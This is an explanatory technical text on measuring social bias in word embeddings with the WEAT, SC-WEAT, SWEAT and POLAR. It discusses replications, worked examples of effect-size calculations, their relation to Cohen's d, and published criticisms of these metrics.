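Caliskan and colleagues chose IATs that measured attitudes across society in general and used published words rather than pictures. They ran the tests on GloVe vectors trained on a web crawl of 840 billion tokens (roughly, words). The vectors have 300 numbers each, cover 2.2 million distinct tokens, and come from counts of neighbouring words within a ten-word window. A corpus of this size includes fairly uncommon first names, which four of the ten tests depend on.

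In the table, the first target group is paired with the first pole. The sizes are the numbers of words in each target group and in each pole. The last two columns give the results from people.

| Target groups | Poles | Sizes | WEAT effect size | IAT effect size | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25, 25 | 1.50 | 1.35 | 32 |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25, 25 | 1.53 | 1.66 | 32 |
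| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32, 25 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 26 |
| The same comparison, names from a hiring study | Pleasant, unpleasant | 16, 25 | 1.50 | none | none |
| The same names as in the row above | Pleasant, unpleasant (short lists) | 16, 8 | 1.28 | none | none |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 8, 8 | 1.81 | 0.72 | 39,000 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 8, 8 | 1.06 | 0.82 | 28,000 |
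| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 8, 8 | 1.24 | 1.47 | 91 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 6, 7 | 1.38 | 1.01 | 135 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant (short lists) | 8, 8 | 1.21 | 1.42 | 43,000 |

The effect sizes range from 1.06 to 1.81, and all ten are statistically significant. The first two tests checked the method on preferences that are nearly universal and not socially sensitive: flowers over insects and instruments over weapons. The other eight applied the method to race, gender, illness and age.

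Two tests have no human result because their names come from a field experiment instead of an IAT. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to 1,300 job advertisements, varying only the applicants' names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. Caliskan and colleagues found that the European American names were also closer to pleasant words, and they treat this as further support for the idea that implicit bias contributed to the employers' decisions. The result is consistent with that explanation but can't establish it, because the vectors contain no information about the employers.

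The disease test has an effect size of 1.38, but the result is hard to interpret. All six words for mental disease describe feelings, such as *sad*, *gloomy* and *tearful*, while the words for physical disease include *influenza*, *virus* and *cancer*. The "permanent" pole contains *chronic*, which is a common medical term for physical illness, and the "temporary" pole contains *unstable*, which often describes people's mental state. These two words could produce some of the effect even if writers think both kinds of illness last equally long.

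All ten results are in the expected direction, which is strong evidence that the vectors contain these associations. But the tests aren't independent. Three compare European American and African American names, two of them with the same names, and the mathematics and science tests share seven of their eight arts words. All ten also test associations that researchers already expected, and none is a control with two groups that people associate equally with the poles. The results show that the WEAT can detect known associations, but they give little evidence of how often it would find one that people don't have. Ten tests are also too few to settle whether the statistics of language reflect all implicit human biases, a possibility Caliskan and colleagues raise.

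### Why the two columns are not comparable

Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing WEAT and IAT effect sizes. The warning applies to every row with a human result, because the IAT divides by variation between people and the WEAT divides by variation between words.

The career and family test shows how much the divisor matters. The effect size is 0.72 in people and 1.81 in the vectors, but this doesn't mean the association is two and a half times as strong in text. The 39,000 people varied in how strongly they associated men with careers, if they did at all, and this variation lowers the human figure. The WEAT figure depends instead on 16 first names that psychologists chose because they were clearly male or female. Adding a few ambiguous names would probably lower it, even if the text stayed the same.

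The sizes in the two columns are also nearly uncorrelated, at about −0.14 across the eight tests with human results. Eight tests are too few for a precise estimate, and all of them come from known effects. In this table, the text and human results match in the direction of the associations but not in their strength.

The materials also differ in a few of the tests. For the science test, the psychologists used words from mathematics and language as well as science and art, while the WEAT used only science and arts words.

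Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021), in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, print the human results beside their WEAT results and write that the two should ideally be close. By that standard, a corpus could look faulty just because its names separate more clearly than people's reaction times do.

### Later runs on other static vectors

The calculation is easy to reproduce. GESIS Methods Hub repeats the mathematics and arts test on the same vectors and gets 1.055, compared with 1.06 in the 2017 paper.

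Repeating the tests with different word vectors is a stricter check. Caliskan and colleagues reran all ten with word2vec vectors trained on about 100 billion words of Google News, and nine were significant. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, used a smaller set of GloVe vectors trained on six billion words of Wikipedia and news. Before applying their proposed whitening correction, they found effect sizes from 0.75 to 1.72, and nine tests were again significant.

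The tests of flowers, instruments, and careers hold up best. In these two runs and in the CBOW and fastText runs by Lauscher and Glavaš, their effect sizes range from 1.17 to 1.89. The largest test of names is much less stable. Its effect size falls from 1.41 to 0.95 with the smaller GloVe set and to 0.58 with word2vec, and the effect vanishes with CBOW and fastText on Wikipedia. The last four tests vary as follows, with "n.s." marking results that are not significant:

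| Test | GloVe, web crawl | word2vec, Google News | GloVe, Wikipedia and news | CBOW, Wikipedia | fastText, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and arts | 1.06 | 0.97 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| Science and arts | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.09 | 0.39 (n.s.) | 1.30 |
| Mental and physical disease | 1.38 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Young and old people's names | 1.21 | −0.08 (n.s.) | 0.75 (n.s.) | 0.09 (n.s.) | −0.61 (n.s.) |

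Lauscher and Glavaš also trained GloVe on tweets, and none of these four associations was significant there. They had expected user-written posts to be more biased than an encyclopedia, and they do not explain the result.

The age test is the weakest of the ten. Caliskan and colleagues attribute its failure with word2vec to the small number of names and their low frequency in the news corpus, which is plausible for names such as *Wilbert* and *Mortimer*. But Ono and colleagues got an effect size of 0.72 from the Google News vectors, compared with −0.08 in the 2017 paper. Their word lists may be the reason. They report identical effect sizes for the two tests of names from the hiring study, which should use different valence lists, so they may have used one pair of lists for both. If they also used the long lists for the age test, that could explain the higher figure. None of this shows that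 the news text lacks an association between youth and pleasantness. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) points out that the WEAT can confirm that a stereotype exists in a set of vectors but can't prove that it doesn't.

Borah and colleagues ran eight of the tests on a much smaller corpus, a sample of Wikipedia with about 46 million words, and trained each algorithm three times. The disease test gave values between 1.2 and 1.43 with word2vec and GloVe, close to the original. With fastText it gave values between −0.94 and −0.93, although fastText trained on all of Wikipedia gives 1.72. The three runs nearly coincide, so the random starting point can't account for the reversal. FastText's use of letter sequences may have contributed, because *stable* and *unstable* share letter sequences but belong to opposite poles, and a small corpus provides less other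 evidence about their meanings. That could make the poles harder to tell apart, but it doesn't explain a strong effect in the other direction.

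## Computing the score of a single word

The WEAT compares groups, so it gives no result for *tulip* alone. The SC-WEAT scores one word, w, against two attribute sets, A and B:

SC-WEAT effect size = [mean_{a∈A} cos(w, a) − mean_{b∈B} cos(w, b)] / std_{x∈A∪B} cos(w, x)

The numerator is the word's association score, s(w, A, B), which the WEAT also uses. The WEAT divides by the standard deviation of the scores of all target words, but a single word has only one score. The SC-WEAT therefore divides by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all the attribute words from both poles together.

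| | WEAT | SC-WEAT |
|---|---|---|
| What it scores | Two groups of target words | One word |
| Numerator | Difference between the groups' mean association scores | The word's association score |
| Denominator | Standard deviation of the association scores of all target words | Standard deviation of the word's cosines with all attribute words |
| Meaning of a positive result | X leans further towards A than Y does | The word is closer on average to A than to B |

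The SC-WEAT effect size is the WEAT effect size with the attribute words as the two groups and each attribute word's cosine with w as its score. The sample in an SC-WEAT consists of these attribute words, 16 with the short valence lists and 50 with the long ones. Scoring more flowers would therefore not make the result for *tulip* more precise.

In a WEAT, all target words share one denominator, so dividing their association scores by it doesn't change their order. In the SC-WEAT, each word has its own denominator, so a word with a smaller association score can have a larger effect size than another word.

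### WEFAT and the origin of the name

The formula first appeared in the 2017 paper, under another name and for another purpose. Caliskan and colleagues wanted to know whether word vectors contain facts about the world. Their Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT) works as follows:

1. Take a set of words, such as the names of occupations, and a number for each word, such as the percentage of workers in that occupation who are women.
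2. Calculate the effect size above for each word, with female and male terms as the poles.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the real-world number from the effect size. The null hypothesis is that the two are unrelated.

The SC-WEAT uses only the second step. It needs no outside facts, so it also works for words that have no matching statistic. Caliskan and colleagues note that, in principle, any algorithm that predicts the statistic from the word's vector would work for a factual test. They chose this one because it is similar to the WEAT, and its scores correlated strongly with job and census data.

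The 2017 paper uses the symbol s(w, A, B) for the difference between means in the WEAT, and for that difference divided by the standard deviation in the WEFAT. Anyone who programs the SC-WEAT from the WEAT definition will leave out the division by the standard deviation.

The later name comes from psychology, where Karpinski and Steinman published the Single-Category Implicit Association Test in 2006. This version drops the second category used in the ordinary Implicit Association Test. In Draine's script for running it, from the software company Millisecond, people sort animal names and words such as *joyful* and *tragic*. In one part, they press one key for animal names and good words and another for bad words. In the other part, animal names share a key with bad words instead. Each part has 72 scored trials, and responding faster when animal names share a key with good words counts as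 a positive attitude to animals.

The D score is a difference in mean response time divided by a standard deviation. Caliskan and Lewis, in *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*, explain that this standard deviation covers all responses from both pairings. The SC-WEAT's denominator likewise covers all attribute words from both poles. However, the name "single-category" is slightly misleading for the SC-WEAT, because it scores a single word, while the category in the human test is still a group of words (eight in Draine's script).

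Interest in scoring one group at a time also predates the name SC-WEAT. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) points to single-category IATs as a way to keep the number of comparisons from growing rapidly with the number of groups. Ten groups would need 45 two-group tests but only ten single-category ones. The paper instead compares each group with all the remaining target words, so there is still a comparison group but no need to choose one.

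Sources disagree about whom to credit:

- Ono and colleagues attribute the SC-WEAT to the 2017 paper.
- Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, write that Toney-Wails and Caliskan introduced it.
- Toney-Wails and Caliskan (2020), in *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*, themselves describe the WEFAT of 2017 as "the single-category WEAT".
- Caliskan and Lewis use only the older name, WEFAT, and compare it to the single-category IAT.
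- Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, a study of a whole vocabulary, cite several earlier papers together.

All these cases use the same formula, which dates from 2017. The ValNorm paper extended it from gender to valence and added a p-value for individual words, because the original p-value applied only to the regression. A study that uses both the formula and the word-level p-value should cite both papers.

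### Two worked examples

Here are invented cosines for two words, with only four attribute words per pole to keep the arithmetic short:

| | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
|---|---|---|
| *holiday* | 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.28, 0.20, 0.15, 0.09 |
| *ticket* | 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.18, 0.17, 0.17, 0.16 |

For *holiday*, the calculation is as follows:

1. The mean cosines are 0.325 with the pleasant words and 0.180 with the unpleasant ones, so the association score is 0.145.
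2. The mean of all eight cosines is 0.2525, and the squared differences from it add up to 0.07395.
3. Dividing by 8 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.0961.
4. The effect size is 0.145 / 0.0961 = 1.51.

For *ticket*, the means are 0.205 and 0.170, so the association score is 0.035. Dividing this by the standard deviation gives an effect size of 0.035 / 0.01984 = 1.76. *Ticket* has about a quarter of *holiday*'s association score but a larger effect size. Using N − 1 instead of N in the standard deviation lowers the two effect sizes to 1.41 and 1.65 but doesn't change their order.

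The table shows why. Every pleasant word is closer to *ticket* than any unpleasant word is, although the nearest two differ by only 0.01. The poles overlap for *holiday*, since one unpleasant word has a cosine of 0.28 and one pleasant word has 0.25. *Holiday* is much closer to pleasant words on average, but its cosines also vary much more within each pole.

So the effect size measures how cleanly a word's cosines separate the two poles. It doesn't measure how strongly the word is charged.

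A simplified diagram in Caliskan and Lewis shows the same thing at the other extreme. It gives *home* cosines of 0.17, 0.20 and 0.25 with three male words and 0.78, 0.70 and 0.80 with three female words. In absolute value, the association score of −0.55 is almost 16 times as large as *ticket*'s, but the effect size works out at −1.98, only about an eighth larger than *ticket*'s.

Their diagram also labels these numbers as cosine distances, but they make sense only as similarities. A cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine, so a larger distance means a weaker association, and *home* would lean towards the male words if these were distances. Some software functions return the distance, and using it in the formula by mistake reverses the sign of every score.

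### When to report the association score as well

The association score is the right measure for finding the most pleasant words in a vocabulary. Sorting by effect size alone would place *ticket* above *holiday*, and could fill the list with bland words whose differences are small but consistent.

A small denominator also makes the effect size sensitive to small changes in the cosines. Suppose the lowest pleasant cosine of each word falls by 0.02, from 0.25 to 0.23 for *holiday* and from 0.19 to 0.17 for *ticket*. *Holiday*'s effect size falls from 1.51 to 1.45 and *ticket*'s from 1.76 to 1.46, so the gap between them almost disappears. A new training run could plausibly shift one cosine by that much. If a word has the same cosine with every attribute word, the denominator is zero and the effect size is undefined.

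The effect size has an advantage over the association score when one attribute word dominates a pole, as *cancer* did with *oncologist*. If a word has the same cosine with 15 of 16 attribute words and a cosine 0.40 higher with the remaining pleasant word, its association score is 0.40 / 8 = 0.05, which is more than *ticket*'s. Its effect size is only 0.52, and it stays at 0.52 however large the difference becomes, because the numerator and denominator grow in proportion. With 25 words per pole, the effect size is 0.29. Unlike a high association score, a high effect size therefore requires agreement among many attribute words.

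As with the WEAT, the effect size is also the better choice for comparing results from different sets of vectors.

Reporting both the association score and the effect size takes little extra work. The entry for *ticket* could give the two mean cosines (0.205 and 0.170), the association score (0.035), the standard deviation (0.020) and the effect size (1.76). The mean cosines show how close the word is to each pole, which neither score does. One way to rank words is to sort them by association score and mark any word with a low effect size, since a few attribute words may be responsible for its position.

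### SWEAT: one topic in two corpora

The SC-WEAT places a word between two poles within one set of vectors. Bianchi, Nicoli and colleagues (2021), in *SWEAT*, use the same idea to compare how two communities write about a topic. Their Sliced Word Embedding Association Test takes one set of topic words, W, and two sets of vectors, E₁ and E₂, each trained on a different corpus:

SWEAT score = Σ_{w∈W} s(w, E₁, A, B) − Σ_{w∈W} s(w, E₂, A, B)

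Here s(w, E₁, A, B) is the association score of w in the first set of vectors. A positive result means that the topic leans further towards A in the first corpus than in the second. The topic in the second corpus takes the place of the WEAT's second target group. The effect size also follows the WEAT, so its denominator is the spread of the topic words' association scores rather than the spread of cosines over attribute words.

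The comparison works only if the pole words mean the same thing in both corpora, since otherwise a difference could come from the poles instead of the topic. Bianchi and colleagues start from a general list of positive and negative words and align the two vector spaces so that their positions correspond. They keep a pole word only if its vector from each corpus is closest to the same word's vector in the other. They also drop words that occur fewer than about 100 times per million. The alignment matters mainly for this filter, because each cosine in the formula compares two vectors from the same space, and rotating a whole space leaves its cosines unchanged.

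Their first test used forums on Reddit in 2014. They expected AnarchoCapitalism to be more positive than Frugal about capitalism, and BabyBumps to be more positive than ChildFree about parenting. Each topic had 12 words, such as *market*, *profit* and *trade* for capitalism. They removed ambiguous words such as *fine*, which can mean a penalty or express approval.

| Forums (first, second) | Topic | SWEAT score | Effect size | Significant at the 1% level |
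|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnarchoCapitalism, Frugal | Capitalism | 0.57 | 1.31 | Yes |
| AnarchoCapitalism, Frugal | Parenting | −0.25 | −0.64 | No |
| ChildFree, BabyBumps | Capitalism | −0.40 | −0.69 | No |
| ChildFree, BabyBumps | Parenting | −0.74 | −1.29 | Yes |

Only the two expected differences are significant. This is encouraging, but the test is easy, since the answers are almost obvious from the forums' names. The score is a sum over 12 words, so 0.57 corresponds to an average difference of about 0.05 per word. The other two effect sizes are not close to zero either, and 12 topic words are too few to establish that those forums agree.

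Like a WEAT result, a SWEAT score is relative. Bianchi and colleagues therefore distinguish a difference in association from polarization, where the topic leans towards opposite poles in the two corpora. To tell them apart, one has to look at each corpus's total before subtracting one from the other. For parenting, the ChildFree total was negative and the BabyBumps total was positive.

Bianchi and colleagues then compared about 40,000 articles from two Italian newspapers, the centre-left *La Repubblica* and *Il Giornale*, which the centre-right politician Silvio Berlusconi indirectly owned. Words connected with Berlusconi leaned further towards the positive pole in *Il Giornale*, with an effect size of −1.33 (negative because *La Repubblica* came first). The direction is plausible, but some of the 12 topic words are doubtful. *Vespa* is also a scooter and the Italian word for a wasp, and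 *iene*, part of the name of a television programme, means hyenas. They warn that even a set of unrelated words can produce a significant result, so such a result doesn't show that the words describe one topic.

### POLAR: one score per user

A score for a whole corpus hides the differences between its writers. Bento, Buzelin and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, address this by giving each user of a website a vector. The method has three steps:

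1. Create an artificial word for each user and place it at the start of every post by that user.
2. Continue training BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words, on these posts. The artificial word acquires a vector, and an extra term in the training pulls this vector towards the average of the words in the user's posts.
3. Calculate the SC-WEAT effect size with the user's vector in place of w.

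Each user has one fixed vector in the same space as ordinary words. The formula is unchanged, so a high score again means that the poles separate cleanly, not necessarily that the user leans strongly towards one of them.

Bento and colleagues tested POLAR on 1,140 Twitter accounts run by AI-powered bots and 1,140 run by people. One pair of poles contrasted words about scams and finance, such as *airdrop*, with phrases about daily life, such as *movie night*. On this pair alone, a randomly chosen bot would rank above a randomly chosen person about 96% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 87% for a pair contrasting toxic with civil language, and combining up to four pairs did no better than the best single pair.

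These figures show that user vectors contain useful information. They are weaker evidence for a general bot detector, because the bots came from a study of one botnet and the best pair may reflect that botnet's subject matter. Bento and colleagues also describe simpler methods for comparison, such as scoring each post and averaging the results, but their results tables cover only POLAR, so it is unclear how much a separate vector for each user adds.

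Their second test, on the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, is harder to accept. The mean effect size for racial slurs against neutral terms was 1.33, and the result was significant for all 2,082 users. This uniformity is suspicious because the method is meant to reveal differences between individuals. The dataset has only 10,568 sentences, about five per user, and user vectors trained on so little text may all be nearly the same. Every user also had a significant score on an axis labelled negative against positive sentiment, with a mean of −0.78. If the sign works as it does on the other axes, all of them leaned towards positive words, which is odd for this forum. The test did not include users from an ordinary forum, who could have shown whether the slur scores reflect Stormfront's language or whether the method would give any user similar scores.

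Bento and colleagues also misread the check on the poles. They call the poles "well separated" because the cosines between their average vectors are 0.74 to 0.86 in the Twitter test and 0.78 to 0.87 in the Stormfront test. Those cosines correspond to angles of roughly 30 to 42 degrees, so the averages point in similar directions. Poles that are close together can still work, as the Twitter results suggest, because subtraction removes what they share. But the remaining difference may be small, and dividing by the standard deviation can hide this, as it did with *ticket*, so the association scores would have been useful here.

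Bento and colleagues also recalculated some Stormfront users' scores after each new post and found a steady drift towards slurs, which they describe as consistent with progressive radicalization. But they chose to show the users who drifted fastest. Some users would drift towards slurs even if scores only fluctuated at random, so these cases can't show that people on the forum generally became more extreme.

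## Reading the effect size

The WEAT and SC-WEAT effect sizes are not quite Cohen's d, although Caliskan and colleagues use its usual symbol, d, for both their WEAT results and the IAT results listed beside them. Readers may therefore judge the WEAT results by the benchmarks for Cohen's d. Both effect sizes are close to Cohen's d when they are small but diverge from it when they are large, and all ten WEAT results from 2017 are large.

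### Cohen's d and its benchmarks

Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' means divided by their pooled standard deviation. The pooled standard deviation measures how far scores lie from the mean of their own group, so the gap between the groups doesn't affect it. If two classes average 65 and 60 on an exam, and the marks within each class have a standard deviation of 10, Cohen's d is 0.5.

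By convention, an effect size d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even a large effect leaves a lot of overlap between the groups. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group 56% of the time when d is 0.2, 64% when it is 0.5 and 71% when it is 0.8, compared with 50% when the groups don't differ.

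### The conversion and the ceiling

The denominator of the WEAT effect size is the standard deviation of all the target words' scores. It includes both the variation within each group and the gap between the groups, so it grows as the gap grows.

The 2017 paper gives no conversion to Cohen's d, but one follows from a few lines of algebra. Take two groups of equal size and divide by N, the number of target words, when calculating the standard deviation. Let Δ be the difference between the group means and v the average of the two groups' variances. Each group's mean lies Δ/2 from the overall mean, so the variance of all the scores is v + Δ²/4. Cohen's d is Δ/√v, and the WEAT effect size is therefore

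d_WEAT = Δ / √(v + Δ²/4) = d / √(1 + d²/4)

(Here d is a number, not the vector between the poles.) When d is very large, the 1 under the root hardly matters and the result approaches d / (d/2) = 2. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* proves by another route that the effect size always lies between −2 and 2. To convert in the other direction, use

d = d_WEAT / √(1 − d_WEAT²/4)

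The WEAT effect size is also twice the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between a score and membership in one of two groups, coded for example as 1 for flowers and 0 for insects. For groups of equal size, this correlation is Δ divided by twice the standard deviation of all the scores. An effect size of 1.5 is thus a correlation of 0.75, which means the grouping accounts for about 56% (0.75 squared) of the variance in the words' scores.

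| WEAT effect size | Point-biserial correlation | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.27 |
| 1.59 (the four flowers and four insects) | 0.79 | 2.60 |
| 1.81 | 0.91 | 4.25 |

The flower example confirms the formula. The squared differences from each group's own mean add up to 0.0020 for the flowers and 0.0038 for the insects. Dividing the total by 8 and taking the square root gives 0.0269. Dividing 0.07 by 0.0269 gives 2.60.

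Up to about 0.8, a reader can ignore the difference between the WEAT effect size and Cohen's d. Above that, the WEAT scale compresses large effects. When the WEAT effect size rises by about a fifth, from 1.5 to 1.81, Cohen's d nearly doubles.

The same conversion works for the SC-WEAT if the two poles have the same number of words, because its formula treats the attribute words as the two groups. *Holiday*, with an effect size of 1.51, has a Cohen's d of 2.30, and *ticket*, with 1.76, has 3.74. The effect size of −1.98 for *home*, from the diagram in Caliskan and Lewis, converts to about −14, so the difference in strength between *home* and *ticket* is much larger as a Cohen's d. The conversion still ranks *ticket* above *holiday*, so the association score is needed on either scale.

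The IAT's D score behaves in the same way. *Understanding the difference between the equations cohen's d and d_biep*, a thread on a support forum for test software, compares the denominators of Cohen's d and D. D's has an extra term for the squared difference between the means, as the WEAT's does. A reply in another thread, *A question on the expressions.d (overall d-score) in the Age IAT*, notes that D also runs from −2 to 2, whereas Cohen's d has no limits.

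Psychologists have criticised D for a weakness that the WEAT effect size shares. *Implications of the Implicit Association Test D-Transformation for Psychological Assessment* uses an algebraic proof and a simulation to argue that D needs random noise to vary between people, and that without it everyone would get an extreme score. In the WEAT, if every flower scored 0.101 and every insect 0.100, the effect size would be 2, its maximum. An effect size near 2 can therefore come from a wide gap between the groups or from very little variation within them.

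### Which standard deviation the software uses

Dividing by N − 1 instead of N multiplies every effect size by √((N − 1)/N). This lowers the maximum to 1.41 for two target words, 1.73 for four, 1.87 for eight, 1.94 for 16 and 1.98 for 50.

The ceiling helps check published numbers. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, work through a test with two male words scoring 0.5 and 0.3 and two female words scoring −0.6 and −0.3. They get an effect size of about 1.93 (the exact value is 1.92). With four words, the effect size cannot exceed 1.73 if the standard deviation is calculated with N − 1, so they must have divided by N. They also give one end of the range of the 2017 results as 2.06, a value that no version of the formula can produce.

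The manual page for an R package, PsychWordVec's *Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) and Single-Category WEAT*, documents a setting called "pooled.sd". Its default value, "Caliskan", applies R's standard function to all the target words' scores, and that function divides by N − 1. Any other value switches to the pooled standard deviation within the groups:

√( [(n₁ − 1)σ₁² + (n₂ − 1)σ₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

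where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes and σ₁ and σ₂ the groups' standard deviations. This turns the result into an ordinary Cohen's d. The flower example has four possible effect sizes, depending on the divisor:

| Standard deviation | Value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| All scores, dividing by N | 0.0442 | 1.59 |
| All scores, dividing by N − 1 (the package's default) | 0.0472 | 1.48 |
| Within groups, dividing by N | 0.0269 | 2.60 |
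| Within groups, dividing by N − 2 (the package's alternative) | 0.0311 | 2.25 |

The manual advises against the alternative because it may overestimate the effect size, especially when there are only a few target words with small variances. "Overestimate" is a little misleading, since 2.25 is a correct value of a different statistic. The warning about small groups is sound, though, because the spread within a group of four words is a rough estimate. If that estimate happens to be small, Cohen's d can become very large, while the WEAT effect size stays below 2.

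Caliskan and colleagues appear to have divided by N − 1 in the 2017 paper. The package does this by default, and for the test of mathematics and arts it gives 1.055 with web-crawl vectors and 0.966 with word2vec vectors, which round to the published 1.06 and 0.97. Dividing by N would have given 1.09 and 1.00. With N − 1, the result of 1.81 for careers and family, which comes from 16 names, corresponds to a usual Cohen's d of about 4.9 instead of 4.25. The result of 1.50 for flowers and insects, which comes from 50 words, still corresponds to 2.27.

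### Whether the benchmarks apply to words

The benchmarks of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for small, medium and large effects come from research on people, where many uncontrolled differences between individuals keep most effects small. The target words in a WEAT are hand-picked, and each word's score already averages over all the texts that mention it and all the attribute words, so values that would be remarkable in a psychology experiment are normal here. All ten results from 2017 count as "large", so the label doesn't distinguish them.

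A "large" effect size can also arise by chance. Suppose the target words' scores are all drawn independently from the same normal distribution, so the groups do not really differ. With eight words in each group, a direct calculation shows that an effect size of at least 0.5 in either direction would occur about 35% of the time, and one of at least 0.8 about one time in eight. With 25 words in each group, an effect size of at least 0.8 would occur less than 1% of the time. The chance of reaching a given benchmark therefore depends on the length of the word lists, which is one reason to read the effect size together with its p-value.

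A better comparison is with other effect sizes from the same set of vectors. The flower and insect result shows roughly how large an uncontroversial association is, and groups of unrelated words show how large an effect can be when there is no real association. Another option is to count the pairs in which the word from one group scores higher than the word from the other. In the flower example, the flower scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of a flower and an insect, or 94%. Calculating this percentage requires no assumptions about the shape of the distributions, and a reader can understand it without knowing any benchmark.

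### Single words and contrived poles

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) argues that the WEAT systematically overestimates associations and is not a suitable measure for word embeddings. The paper proves that when each target group contains one word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the gap between the two words' scores, because the standard deviation is exactly half that gap. In one of its tests, *dog* and *cat* differ by 0.001 in their association with *womanly* and *manly*, and the effect size is 2.0.

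They also show that a researcher can choose the poles to get a desired result. *Door* is more male than *curtain* when the poles are *masculine* and *feminine*, but more female when the poles are *man* and *woman*. The effect size is at its maximum in both cases.

The proof is correct, but it is an argument against groups of one word more than against the WEAT. The 2017 tests have at least six words in each target group, and the effect size reaches its maximum only if all the words in a group have the same score. The example in the PsychWordVec manual is closer to the one-word case. It compares *king* and *King* with *queen* and *Queen*, and since the two spellings probably have similar scores, the result is likely to be near the maximum whatever the poles are. The reversal of *door* and *curtain* likewise depends on using a single word for each pole, with no other words to average out its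 quirks. Longer lists are harder to manipulate, although published lists of reasonable length have also given conflicting results.

Another proof, by Ethayarajh and colleagues, applies to lists of any length. They define a word as unbiased if its occurrences with *male* and with *female* are interchangeable in the table of counts that the algorithm summarises. Under ideal conditions, the word's vector then has the same dot product with both words' vectors. But the cosine also divides by the vectors' lengths, and frequent words tend to have longer vectors. For example, if a word's vector has length 5 and a dot product of 3 with each of two pole words, whose vectors have lengths 5 and 6, the cosines are 3/25 = 0.12 and 3/30 = 0.10. The word therefore leans towards the rarer pole word by 0.02. This matters less for gender, where most words have a partner of similar frequency, than for pleasant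 and unpleasant words, which don't come in pairs. The effect can just as easily hide a true association with the more frequent pole, so the proof doesn't establish that the test "systematically overestimates" association.

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, reply that this definition of bias is about how words occur together in the training text, and that it is unclear how much vector length affects fairness when people use the embeddings. A cosine-based measure is appropriate for applications that rely on the cosine directly, such as grouping similar documents. They add that dividing by length gives each target word the same weight in a group's average. The effect of frequency is a distortion if the purpose is to measure what the corpus contains, but it is part of the answer if the purpose is to find out how software that uses cosines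 will treat a word.

Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association (RIPA) as a replacement. It takes the differences between paired vectors, such as *man* minus *woman*, finds the main direction they share, and calculates the dot product of a word's vector with that direction. Because RIPA doesn't divide by a standard deviation, a tiny difference gives a tiny score. Using it, they found that a common version of word2vec does not, on average, make most words more gendered than they are in the corpus, but does amplify the association for stereotyped words such as *nurse*. The method needs natural pairs, so it suits gender better than valence.

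### Comparing one embedding with another

Many researchers use the WEAT to decide which of two embeddings is more biased, or whether a debiasing method has worked. Schröder and colleagues point out that these uses require more of the test than its original use in 2017, when Caliskan and colleagues only set out to show that associations exist.

*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, a shorter paper from the same group, sets two requirements for such comparisons. A score is "comparable" if its highest and lowest possible values don't depend on the attribute words. It is "trustworthy" if it is zero only when every target word is equally close to both poles.

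The association score is trustworthy, but it can't be compared across models, because its maximum is the distance between the two poles' average vectors, which varies from model to model. The paper reports distances from 0.198 to 5.206 for ten language models. The upper figure is impossible if all vectors have been rescaled to length 1, as the formula requires, because two averages of such vectors can't be more than 2 apart. The paper probably used unscaled vectors, so the real range may be narrower, but the formula still makes the score's maximum depend on this distance.

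The effect size always lies between −2 and 2, so it can be compared across embeddings, but it is not trustworthy. If two flowers score 0.10 and −0.10 and two insects also score 0.10 and −0.10, the effect size is zero even though every word leans towards one pole. Zero is the correct result for a test of only whether the groups differ, but it doesn't prove that the words are neutral. If all four words score 0.10, the effect size is undefined because the standard deviation is zero.

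"Comparable" has a narrow meaning here. Two thermometers may both run from 0 to 100 and still disagree about everything in between. In an experiment with DistilBERT, a small language model, the paper compared stereotypically male and female job titles. A smaller selection of titles separated the two groups more clearly than a larger one did but had a lower effect size. An invented example shows how this can happen:

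| | Scores in group X | Scores in group Y | Pairs with X ahead | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding 1 | 0.20, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | −0.02, −0.02, −0.02, −0.20 | 16 of 16 | 1.28 |
| Embedding 2 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, −0.01 | 0.01, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05 | 15 of 16 | 1.61 |

The groups don't overlap in the first embedding, and the difference between their means is 0.13, compared with 0.07 in the second. The second still has the larger effect size, because one extreme word in each group of the first embedding raises the standard deviation more than the difference between the means.

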